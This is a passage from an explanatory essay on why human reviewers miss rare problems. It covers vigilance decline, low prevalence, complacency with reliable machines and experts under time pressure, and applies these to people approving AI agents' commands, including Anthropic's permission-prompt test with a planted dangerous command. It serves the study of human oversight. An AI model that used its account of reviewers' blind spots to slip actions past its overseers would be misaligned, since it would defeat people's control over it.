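Later studies support a loss of sensitivity less well than they support a stricter criterion or more lapses. Gyles and colleagues (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the work online and compared the first and last four minutes. The evidence was decisive for more lapses and strong for a stricter criterion, but very weak for lower sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues, in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people. An earlier analysis of those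 data had found a loss of sensitivity, but the new analysis suggested lapses instead. Inman, Sato and colleagues' preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (2023), also attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

All these experiments used simple visual judgments, such as how far apart two marks were, whereas reviewers of automated decisions mostly read words and numbers. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task closer to that kind of work in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds the screen showed four three-digit numbers, each representing activity on a server. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, but the two ranges overlapped. People judged from all four numbers together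 whether the activity was malicious, which it was 20% of the time. The main session lasted 12 minutes.

The researchers assumed that a person is either attentive or lapsing on each trial. An attentive person estimates the average of the four numbers, with some error, and says yes if the estimate is above a cutoff. A lapsing person guesses without using the numbers. The probability of a yes is then

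P(yes) = (1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ) / τ) + φ × π

R is the true average of the four numbers and κ is the cutoff. τ is the typical size of the person's error in estimating the average, so a larger τ means lower sensitivity. φ is the lapse rate, π is the chance of guessing yes during a lapse, and Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion. The first half of the formula covers attentive trials and the second half lapses.

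Across the whole experiment, the detection rate fell by about one percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Lapses rose from about 5% of trials in the first four minutes to 7% in the last four, and people became less likely to guess yes when they lapsed. But τ fell from 8.7 to 8.0, meaning that attentive people got slightly better at the task, while the cutoff stayed just below 499. For a screen whose numbers average 510, the formula with the group's average values gives a yes about 89% of the time at the start and 90% at the end, because the improvement in estimating makes up for the extra lapses.

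That result is only partly reassuring, because signals made up a fifth of all trials, far more than in most review work. The instructions also told people that 500 was roughly the dividing line, so they had little reason to move their cutoff. The researchers contrast their result with a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, in which no more than 2% of trials were signals and detection fell by about 35 percentage points from one six-minute block to the next.

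The researchers also removed 20 of their 200 participants because their d′ was below 0.25 in at least one of three four-minute blocks. This rule, which they had announced in advance, was meant to exclude people who had misunderstood the task. But it would also exclude the people a manager would most want to know about, those who started well and then gave up.

### Exhaustion or boredom

The *resource-depletion* account holds that monitoring is hard mental work that uses up a limited capacity faster than the person can restore it. It predicts that performance will decline faster on harder tasks, that sensitivity will fall as the capacity runs down, and that performance will recover after rest. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites several experiments in which performance declined faster on harder tasks, and one in which lack of sleep made the decline worse.

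According to the *mind-wandering* account, the task gives people so little to do that they get bored and their attention drifts to their own thoughts. This predicts more lapses as time passes, and a steeper decline when the work is duller. Consistent with this, people report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and some experiments found that people performed better when researchers made the task more varied or gave them a second thing to do.

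The two explanations call for nearly opposite changes to a review job. If reviewers are exhausted, their employer should simplify each case and give them less to do, but if they are bored, simpler cases could lead them to miss more problems. A break would help in either case, so Mackworth's finding that people recovered after a half-hour break does not show which explanation is right.

His telephone message is more informative because detection rose at once, and a few words of encouragement cannot restore a depleted resource. People may have been saving some capacity, as a defender of the depletion account could argue, but that makes the account harder to test. The number-monitoring experiment is also hard to reconcile with depletion, since attentive people improved over time. Its lapse rate averaged about 6%, close to the rate at which people in an earlier study said they were off task when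 asked.

In 2015, Thomson and colleagues proposed a compromise called *resource control*, in which a person's capacity stays the same throughout the session but their control over it weakens, so more of it goes to daydreaming. Another account treats the decline as a mostly unconscious choice, in which people weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing. Rewards improve performance only briefly, however, which suggests that this choice doesn't fully explain the decline.

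Boredom and exhaustion could both impair detection, so reviewers may perform best with a moderate workload. In 2022, Luna and colleagues found that people's performance declined over time under low and high mental loads but not under a medium one. A later experiment did not find the same pattern.

### One failure in half an hour

Most vigilance experiments show each person dozens of signals, but a late-stage threat may occur only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore gave each person one failure to catch in a 30-minute session, in either the first or last ten minutes.

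One group used a flight simulator to keep an aircraft on course, manage its fuel and watch an automated system that monitored the engines, all at the same time. A second group only watched that system. A third group did a simple visual vigilance task with no simulator. In the first and third groups, more people caught the failure when it came early than when it came late. The second group caught it equally often in both periods.

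This result is hard to fit with the view that a long watch always wears people down. The people who did not decline had a fairly complex display and no other tasks, which may have kept them occupied without overloading them. That would fit the idea that people perform best with a moderate workload. All three groups worked for half an hour, so the result also supports the human-factors view that how the job is arranged matters.

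But when each person faces only one failure, each contributes a single yes or no, so an experiment needs many people to detect a decline. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 65%, it would need nearly 140 people with an early failure and another 140 with a late one. A much smaller experiment could easily miss that fall. The equal detection rates in this condition show that a large decline is not inevitable, but they don't rule out a modest one.

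Peter Hancock, a human-factors researcher, has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, because experimenters force people to sit through tasks that nobody would design for real work. In response, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites findings of similar declines in people supervising automated cars and in military surveillance. Hancock's argument still partly applies to review work, because a reviewer can usually stretch, ask a colleague or look something up, and interruptions like these helped Mackworth's observers. Approving an AI agent's commands may be closer to the laboratory tasks, because the prompts arrive one after another and most need only a single keystroke.

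### Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment

In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, each of the 1,053 testers also faced only one dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% blocked it, but the rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts.

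The study differs from real use in ways that could make its numbers too high or too low. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, but some participants may have taken less because they had nothing of their own at stake. A developer working on a live database might read more carefully at the start and lose less of that care as the session goes on.

The drop is probably not due to chance. Anthropic's article does not say how many testers saw the command early or late, but if everyone belonged to either the 17% group or the 5% group, the overall figure of 13.6% implies that roughly 300 people were in the late group. A gap of 12 percentage points between groups of that size would almost never arise by chance. Some testers probably fell between the two groups, so the late group may have been smaller, but it would have to be very small for chance to be a plausible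 explanation.

The commands probably did not get harder to recognize either. Anthropic also ran its automated check on them, and it blocked about the same share regardless of session length. If the late commands had been more subtle, the check would probably have missed more of them. This evidence is only indirect, because a person and a program can find different things difficult.

The more serious problem is that the article does not say whether the position of the dangerous prompt was chosen at random, either by Anthropic or by the vendor. If it wasn't, the people who saw the prompt late may have differed from the others from the start. For instance, if the prompt was swapped in after a set amount of time, people who approved everything within a second or two would have got through more prompts by then than people who read each one, so the late group would contain more careless people.

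Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that careful testers block 20% of dangerous commands throughout a session and careless ones block 5%. If four-fifths of the early group and none of the late group are careful, the early group will block 17% and the late group 5%. Those are the figures Anthropic reported, but in this example no tester gets worse. The groups are unlikely to have differed this much, but a smaller difference could explain some of the drop. Choosing the position at random would have prevented the problem.

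Without a false alarm rate, we also can't determine the cause of any real decline. Anthropic's interest in replacing the prompts is a reason to want to know the group sizes and how the groups were assigned, though not a reason to think the figures are wrong.

Even if the whole drop is real, it accounts for only a small part of the failure. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early group, they would have blocked about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and about 870 would still have got through. Shorter sessions or regular breaks might help testers block those 36 or so extra commands, but would not address the failures in the early group, where more than four in five testers approved a dangerous command.

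### Air traffic controllers and code reviewers

Most of this research used students, online volunteers or paid testers. People who do such work for a living may have learned to pace themselves. *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* (Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 licensed controllers at a working control center. The controllers took a three-minute test within an hour before a shift, during a scheduled break, and within an hour after the shift. A stimulus appeared every three seconds, and the controllers pressed a button as quickly as they could. The analysis covers 471 of these tests, from day and night shifts.

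The controllers responded more slowly after a shift than before it, with more responses taking longer than half a second, and they reported feeling sleepier. The researchers counted a response as a miss if it took more than a second. But misses were rare, and their number did not rise significantly during the shift. Drogoul and colleagues think that tired controllers gave up some speed to stay accurate.

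This somewhat supports the belief that competent, motivated people can keep up their performance through a long shift. But a three-minute test is a change from the job, and Mackworth's telephone call showed how much a change can help. The test also only required people to respond to something obvious. A tired controller might be more likely to miss a conflict between two flight paths that looked normal at first.

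Even before their shifts began, the controllers were slower than 36 healthy young adults who had been awake for 20 hours. Drogoul and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting fatigue from irregular hours. However, the controllers were 42 on average and the comparison group 23, so age could explain part of the difference. If the fatigue is real, people may already be tired when a session starts, and a study that measures only the change during a shift will underestimate the effect of tiredness.

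Code review, in which software developers check each other's code, provides better evidence about missed problems. Common review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, mostly professional developers, to review a change made up of five short files. They hid one defect in the first file and a different one in the last. They renamed the files for a randomly chosen part of the group so that the two defects swapped positions, which meant that everyone reviewed the same code and only the order differed.

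One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, although the description above it said they should get 10% off. When that file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other defect was a missing instruction that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the United Kingdom. It was found by 26 of the 50 people (52%) who saw it first and 24 of the 56 (43%) who saw it last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

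The discount result is stronger evidence of a real order effect than Anthropic's figures, because participants were randomly assigned to an order. Detection fell sharply within just five files of about 50 lines each, so ordinary fatigue seems an unlikely explanation. Many participants may instead have given the last file less time, since it was on their screens for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. They may have felt that they had done enough, or they may have run out of patience. It is not clear why this would affect one defect more than the other. Checking the discount rule meant comparing the code with a written description, and perhaps hurrying makes people worse at that kind of check in particular.

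Reviewers in real projects also comment less on later files. Fregnan and colleagues found this in 219,476 sets of changes from 138 open-source projects, even after accounting for the size of each file's changes and whether the file was a test. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer can read a file carefully and find nothing to say.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined whether reviewers also miss more bugs in later files. They used 330,343 sets of changes from 182 projects and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next recorded change to it was part of a bug fix. The share of such files rose from 56.7% in the first position to 61.5% in the thirtieth, but the correlation between position and missed bugs was only 0.022, close to zero.

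That is a much smaller effect than in the experiment, but the measure is crude. It identifies bug fixes from words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' notes, and by this standard more than half of the files had a missed bug. That much noise could hide a real effect. Position is also confounded with size, because only a large set of changes has a thirtieth file. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file reduced the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so reviewers of large changes may give each file less attention from the start.

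Developers are divided on whether file order affects their reviews. In an earlier survey by the same team, 63.9% of 1,355 developers were worried or unsure about whether the default order made them miss bugs. But when Fregnan and colleagues asked their participants whether the discount defect's position had influenced their own result, 72.6% said no. The researchers see this as a mismatch between what developers believe and what happens. Yet most of those who said no may have been right, because a 25-percentage-point gap in detection could arise if the order changed the outcome for only a quarter of participants. Each participant saw the files in only one order, though, so none of them could know whether they would have found the defect in the other.

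## Do rare problems and reliable machines make reviewers miss more?

Mackworth's observers saw one skipped step in about every hundred movements, but a reviewer may face one bad decision in a thousand. Rarity alone can make people miss more, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this with an artificial version of airport baggage screening. People looked at one image at a time, for as long as they liked, and said whether it contained a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

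In Mackworth's test, anyone who looked away when the signal appeared missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray image, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A permission prompt does too, so people who miss a rare target in either task had the chance to see it.

Some of these misses are accidental key presses. After hundreds of harmless images, people may press "no" before they have finished thinking. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer, but Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people still often missed some kinds of rare target. A confirmation screen might therefore help a developer who approved a command by reflex, but not one who thought the command was safe.

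### Why people miss rare targets

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which targets were rare (1% to 30% of images) and searches in which about half of the images contained one. When targets were rare, people's decision criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data. But the shift is so large that missing studies are unlikely to account for all of it.

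When targets are rare, people seem to become stricter both by demanding more evidence before calling something a target and by giving up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that searchers look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. A developer who reads only the start of a long command is doing much the same, and being more willing to object won't help them catch a problem in the part they didn't read.

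Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. If nearly every image is harmless, that feedback mostly confirms that "no" was correct. Without feedback, the shift can reverse when people sort single items into categories, so that they start to count milder cases as examples of the rare kind. A developer who approves commands gets reassuring feedback all day, seeing at once that nothing went wrong, while a caseworker who passes a benefit decision may never hear about it again. The prevalence effect might therefore be stronger for the developer, although these experiments used images, not commands or benefit claims.

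*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. The researchers had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and examined how often their minds wandered. But if mind wandering were the whole explanation, d′ should fall as targets become rarer. Suppose people catch 93% of common targets and wrongly flag 5% of harmless images. For lapses alone to lower the detection rate to 70%, they would have to answer "no" without looking about a quarter of the time, and d′ would drop from 3.1 to 2.3. Caruso and colleagues found no consistent drop in d′, so lapses probably explain only part of the effect.

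Lapses in attention may matter more for someone who watches a process as it runs. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) asked 56 people to spot the few images in a rapid stream that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest. A moment's inattention was enough to miss one of these targets for good. Targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images, and people were better at telling them apart from the other images (a higher d′) when targets were more common.

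### Radiologists and airport screeners

Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, which makes it a good setting for studying the prevalence effect among professionals. Experiments there are difficult, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) avoided this problem by adding 100 old mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work under invented patient details. They spread the cases over nine months, so the prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the 14 specialist radiologists reported noticing that a case did not belong. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where they knew they were in a study.

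The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. So the cancers were visible to a specialist under different conditions. The 30% is not an estimate of the hospital's usual miss rate, because some of the test images were older mammograms that an earlier reader had already judged normal.

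Evans and colleagues could not make prevalence the only difference between the two settings. They argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should care more about patients they believe are real. That is reasonable, but people in a laboratory also know they are being tested and don't have the rest of a day's work to get through.

A stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation either. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined with the miss rates, this gives a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. With just 50 cancers, the gap in d′ could be due to chance, but the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic. In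 an earlier laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not affect how well radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones. A later analysis of the same data found that prevalence did affect their confidence, which would fit a change in criterion.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that Wolfe and colleagues also found the effect in newly trained US airport screeners in 2013. Caruso and colleagues pooled studies and found no reliable difference in the size of the effect between professionals and novices. This counts against the view that competent people can allow for rarity, although most of the studies tested novices, and few used a prevalence below 1%.

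Mitroff and Biggs examined much rarer targets with data from a mobile game in which players search X-rayed luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players caught 92% of items of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had nothing at stake and had less practice with the rarest items, so these rates don't apply to airports. But the result suggests that how often people miss a problem depends on how rare that kind of problem is, as well as how rare problems are overall. A reviewer who regularly catches small errors in code might still miss a rare command that deletes a database.

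### How strict should a reviewer be?

It can be reasonable for a reviewer to require more evidence before flagging a problem when problems are rare. Evans and colleagues point out that someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is probably wrong, and should want better evidence than someone who thinks they have seen a bird. Signal detection theory can show exactly how much evidence a reviewer should want.

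Let p be the prevalence. Suppose that an item looks suspicious to a degree that is L times as likely for a bad item as for a harmless one. L is called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is bad are L × p / (1 − p). If the item is bad, flagging it gains the value of a catch and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is harmless, flagging it gives up the value of a correct pass and adds the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore the better choice, on average, when

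L × p × (value of a catch + cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm)

Rearranging this gives the smallest likelihood ratio at which the reviewer should flag an item:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

When the two bell curves are equally wide, the likelihood ratio at a distance c above the midpoint between their peaks is e^(d′ × c). Setting this ratio equal to β gives the best criterion, c = ln β / d′.

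The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, 10 of them bad, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2. The first column is the payoff term for problems (a catch plus a miss) divided by the payoff term for harmless items.

| Payoff for problems, relative to harmless items | β | Best c | Bad decisions caught, of 10 | Good decisions wrongly flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 999 | 3.45 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
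| 10 times | 99.9 | 2.30 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 100 times | 9.99 | 1.15 | 4.4 | 157 |
| 999 times | 1 | 0 | 8.4 | 1,585 |

With equal payoffs, the ideal reviewer catches only 0.7% of the bad decisions, even with perfect concentration and the best possible use of the evidence. They let almost everything through because, at this prevalence, even a very suspicious decision is usually harmless. If problems matter 999 times as much, the payoffs exactly offset the rarity, and the best criterion is neutral again.

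If a false alarm wastes ten minutes, a miss wastes more, and correct answers have no value of their own, then a neutral criterion makes sense only if a miss wastes about 166 hours. Losing a production database could easily waste that much of a company's time. However, the reviewer's own incentives may be different, because the reviewer spends the ten minutes and has to explain the delay, while another team may have to deal with the miss. Reviewers whose manager praises them for speed and never mentions misses have good reason to behave like the reviewer in the first row, however alert they are. What an employer rewards can therefore matter as much as how attentive reviewers are.

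Real reviewers seem to adjust less than the formula recommends. The radiologists' error rates in the clinic would be about ideal if a missed cancer mattered 80 times as much as a false alarm. In the laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, their error rates would be ideal if a missed cancer mattered less than twice as much. If they had applied the 80-to-1 ratio there, they would have flagged nearly every case, including about 94% of the healthy ones. These rough figures suggest that radiologists moved their criterion in the right direction, but not nearly far enough.

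Changing the payoffs helps somewhat. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, exaggerated how many cancers people had missed in a mammogram task. People became so ready to flag images that the usual effect reversed. An employer could hardly keep giving false feedback for long, but could raise the prevalence without it by planting known problems among the real items.

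### Monitoring a reliable machine

If a machine makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, the prevalence of mistakes for its reviewer is 0.1%. Studies of automation complacency therefore often involve rare problems too, so it is hard to tell whether people miss a failure because they trust the machine or because failures are rare. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, varied both how consistent a machine was and how often it failed.

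Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at catching malfunctions the system missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the system's failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

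Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an earlier version with 24 people in more detail. Of the 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, the system dealt with 14 on its high setting and nine on its low setting, leaving two or seven for the person to catch, each within ten seconds. People with the variable system were soon catching more than 80% of these, while those with the constant system stayed well below that. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the constant system improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

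Rarity does not explain this difference, because the two groups faced the same number of failures on average before the shutdown. Within the constant group, people who saw seven failures every ten minutes did not do significantly better than people who saw two, but with so few people, the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers think that people form an opinion of a machine when they first use it and have no reason to revise it if the machine never changes. People who supervise AI agents may do something similar. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), supervisors resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

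The researchers had told everyone in the earlier version that the automation was not completely reliable, so knowing about a system's limits may not be enough to make reviewers compensate for them. But people did well when monitoring was their only task, which suggests that they are capable of the job. Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure study gave a similar result. Most users of AI agents also have their own work to finish, which makes them more like the people who had to fly the aircraft.

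Even the high setting caught only 87.5% of malfunctions, and most machines that people trust with important work are far more reliable than that. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring its displays, and the researchers also tested whether they caught a single automation failure over three sessions. People monitored much less effectively at realistic levels of reliability, and they got worse as they gained experience with the system. They also did worse when the displays were harder to monitor. This is some of the best evidence for Bainbridge's claim that a better machine makes the reviewer's job harder.

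People also trusted the system more as it became more reliable. The dissertation behind this work, Bailey's *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), reports that people with more trust and confidence in automation monitored it less well overall. But trust may not have caused the poor monitoring. Some people may have trusted the system more because they had noticed fewer of its failures.

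A more reliable machine can reduce harm even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a machine makes an error in 1% of cases and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 20 errors get through in every 10,000 cases. If a better machine makes an error in 0.1% of cases and its reviewers catch only 30%, just seven get through. The public is better off, provided that the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones. But an organization that still counts on its reviewers to catch 80% will greatly overestimate how well its last check works.

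### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, a human-factors researcher, objected that missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent. A pilot with other things to do should not stare at a gauge that almost never goes wrong. The best strategy may be to glance at it now and then, and even someone who does this perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often. In a passage from 2000 that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, Moray and Inagaki also write that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

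The same reasoning applies to review at work. Suppose that one document in 1,000 contains a serious error, a proper check takes five minutes, and the check catches 80% of errors. A company then needs about 104 hours of checking to catch each error. If fixing an error later takes 40 hours, reviewers who skip the checks save the company time, but if it takes 400 hours, they should check every document. Skipped checks alone therefore don't show whether a reviewer is complacent.

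Moray's objection is a serious problem for the flight-simulator experiments, which measured how many failures people caught, not how often they looked. In the 1992 version, the researchers had also told people to focus on the two manual tasks. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, therefore calculated the best way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation. They found that people should check equally often however reliable the automation is. Applying the model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently than they should have. But those people became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less so.

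Defenders of the idea can reply that people with the variable system caught more failures and performed the two manual tasks about as well as everyone else. If the extra monitoring didn't measurably hurt their other work, people with the constant system could probably have done it too. Later definitions of complacency generally include Moray's condition that people check less than they should. The reply is fairly convincing for the simulator, where researchers can measure performance on every task. In most workplaces, nobody has estimated how often the system fails or how much harm a failure does, and without those estimates a manager has little basis for calling a reviewer complacent.

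### AI advice changes the prevalence

When an AI system flags suspicious items for a reviewer, it splits the full set of items into two groups with different rates of problems. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked university participants without medical expertise to look for cancer in 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed it. A simulated computer aid flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 healthy ones. Cancer was therefore present in about 18% of the flagged images and 5% of the rest.

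A reader with equal payoffs and a d′ of 2 should use a stricter criterion for images that the aid did not flag, according to the formula for β. This ideal reader would catch about 60% of the flagged cancers and 33% of the unflagged ones. The aid would raise the overall detection rate from 46% to 51%, but the reader would miss more of the unflagged cancers than without the aid. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a sensible use of the advice.

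Patterson and Kunar did find that people relied too much on the aid, in that they made more mistakes when it was wrong. People missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only on images with a suspected cancer, rather than on every image. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the aid was, so participants could not have calculated the ideal criterion. In earlier experiments, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) likewise found that correct prompts reduced misses and incorrect ones increased them. Wrong advice can also mislead professionals. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists did better without AI advice when the AI had missed the cancer.

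Rarity can also affect the AI system before anyone reviews its output, because developers often train these systems on human-labeled examples. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people labeling medical images missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one study, they missed more than half of the targets at a prevalence of 10%. If a developer trained a system on those labels without correcting them, more than half of the rare problems in its training data would be marked harmless.

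## Does expertise protect a reviewer who is short of time?

In most of the experiments on rare targets, people could look at each image for as long as they liked, but reviewers at work often can't. An employer might hope to make up for the lack of time by hiring experts, who work faster than novices and know where problems tend to be. Whether that is enough depends on how time pressure affects an expert's judgment.

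### What speed costs

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 in work on memory. In this model, a person choosing between two answers gathers evidence a little at a time and keeps a running total, which starts at zero. The person answers "problem" if the total climbs to +a and "harmless" if it falls to −a. When the item really is a problem, the total drifts upward at an average speed v. But the evidence is noisy, and random swings of typical size s sometimes carry the total to the wrong boundary first. The chance of that is

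error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av / s²))

The average decision time, T, follows from the error rate. The total climbs at an average speed of v, so when the person answers it has reached vT on average. It is also at +a for every right answer and −a for every wrong one, which averages out at a × (1 − 2 × error rate). Setting the two equal gives

T = (a / v) × (1 − 2 × error rate)

The boundary a is the amount of evidence a person requires before giving either answer, so someone in a hurry has a lower one. If v and s are both 1, lowering a from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average decision time by about 70%, from 0.76 to 0.23, and raises the error rate from 12% to 27%. A careful person therefore spends most of their time removing the last 15 percentage points of error, which makes that extra work tempting to skip.

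In this model, experts have a faster drift because they learn more from each glance. The table compares a novice with an expert whose drift is twice as fast. Reviewers in the last column expect the item to be harmless, perhaps because problems are rare or a machine has already approved it, so they start halfway to the lower boundary.

| Reviewer | v | a | Error rate | Average decision time | Problems missed when starting halfway to "harmless" |
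|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful novice | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 36% |
| Hurried novice | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 | 54% |
| Careful expert | 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 | 14% |
| Hurried expert | 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.19 | 36% |

The hurried expert is as accurate as the careful novice and takes a quarter of the time. But hurrying raises the expert's error rate nearly sevenfold, compared with a little more than twofold for the novice. It also reduces the expert's advantage over the novice. The odds of a right answer are exp(2av / s²), so the careful expert's odds are about 7.4 times the careful novice's, while the hurried expert's are only 2.7 times the hurried novice's.

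If the screen shows nothing that distinguishes a bad item from a harmless one, v is zero and the error rate is 50%, no matter how long anyone looks. Researchers mostly use the model for simple choices that take a second or two. Reading a contract or a code change involves many such choices, so the numbers in the table only illustrate the direction of each effect.

### Grandmasters in a hurry

Chess lets researchers separate the effect of time from that of knowledge, because the same player plays both slow and fast games and a computer can grade every move. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, used a chess program to find the blunders of 23 grandmasters in hundreds of games. The grandmasters made about five serious blunders per thousand moves in slow games and about seven in rapid ones, and the rapid blunders were also larger. The same players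 had also played rapid games blindfold, keeping the position in their heads, and their blunders in those games showed no clear difference from those in rapid games where they could see the board.

Some psychologists had argued that strong chess players rely mainly on recognizing familiar patterns, which takes very little time. Burns (2004) supported this in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, finding that results in five-minute games accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings, even though those games allowed less than 5% of the normal time. This suggests that expertise holds up fairly well under time pressure.

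Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) examined games on an online chess server and in world championship matches in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*. They found that the difference in skill between two players predicted the winner less well as the games got faster. This is consistent with Burns, since the stronger player usually remains stronger. But the margin shrinks, as in the drift-diffusion model, and both players make more mistakes. A hospital needs to know how many tumors its hurried radiologist misses, and it gains little from knowing that the radiologist is still better than a hurried trainee.

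Chess players also have an advantage over most reviewers, because they know that every move counts. Even so, they sometimes miss something a beginner could see. In November 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, moved his queen in a game against the program Deep Fritz in Bonn and allowed checkmate on the next move. He said afterwards that he had not felt tired and had checked the line repeatedly over several moves, so haste does not seem to explain the mistake. The checkmate involved a knight on an unusual square, and Kramnik may not have had that pattern in mind, in which case another minute of the same checking would not have helped.

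#### When a familiar answer blocks a better one

Knowledge can also hinder an expert. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position with a well-known five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one, and asked them to find the shortest. The players found the five-move checkmate and said they were looking for a quicker one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. Comparable players readily found the shorter solution when the familiar one was not available.

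In *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), the same researchers measured the size of the effect. The familiar solution lowered players' performance to about the level of people three standard deviations below them in skill. Stronger players were less susceptible, but it took a great deal of expertise to make a difference.

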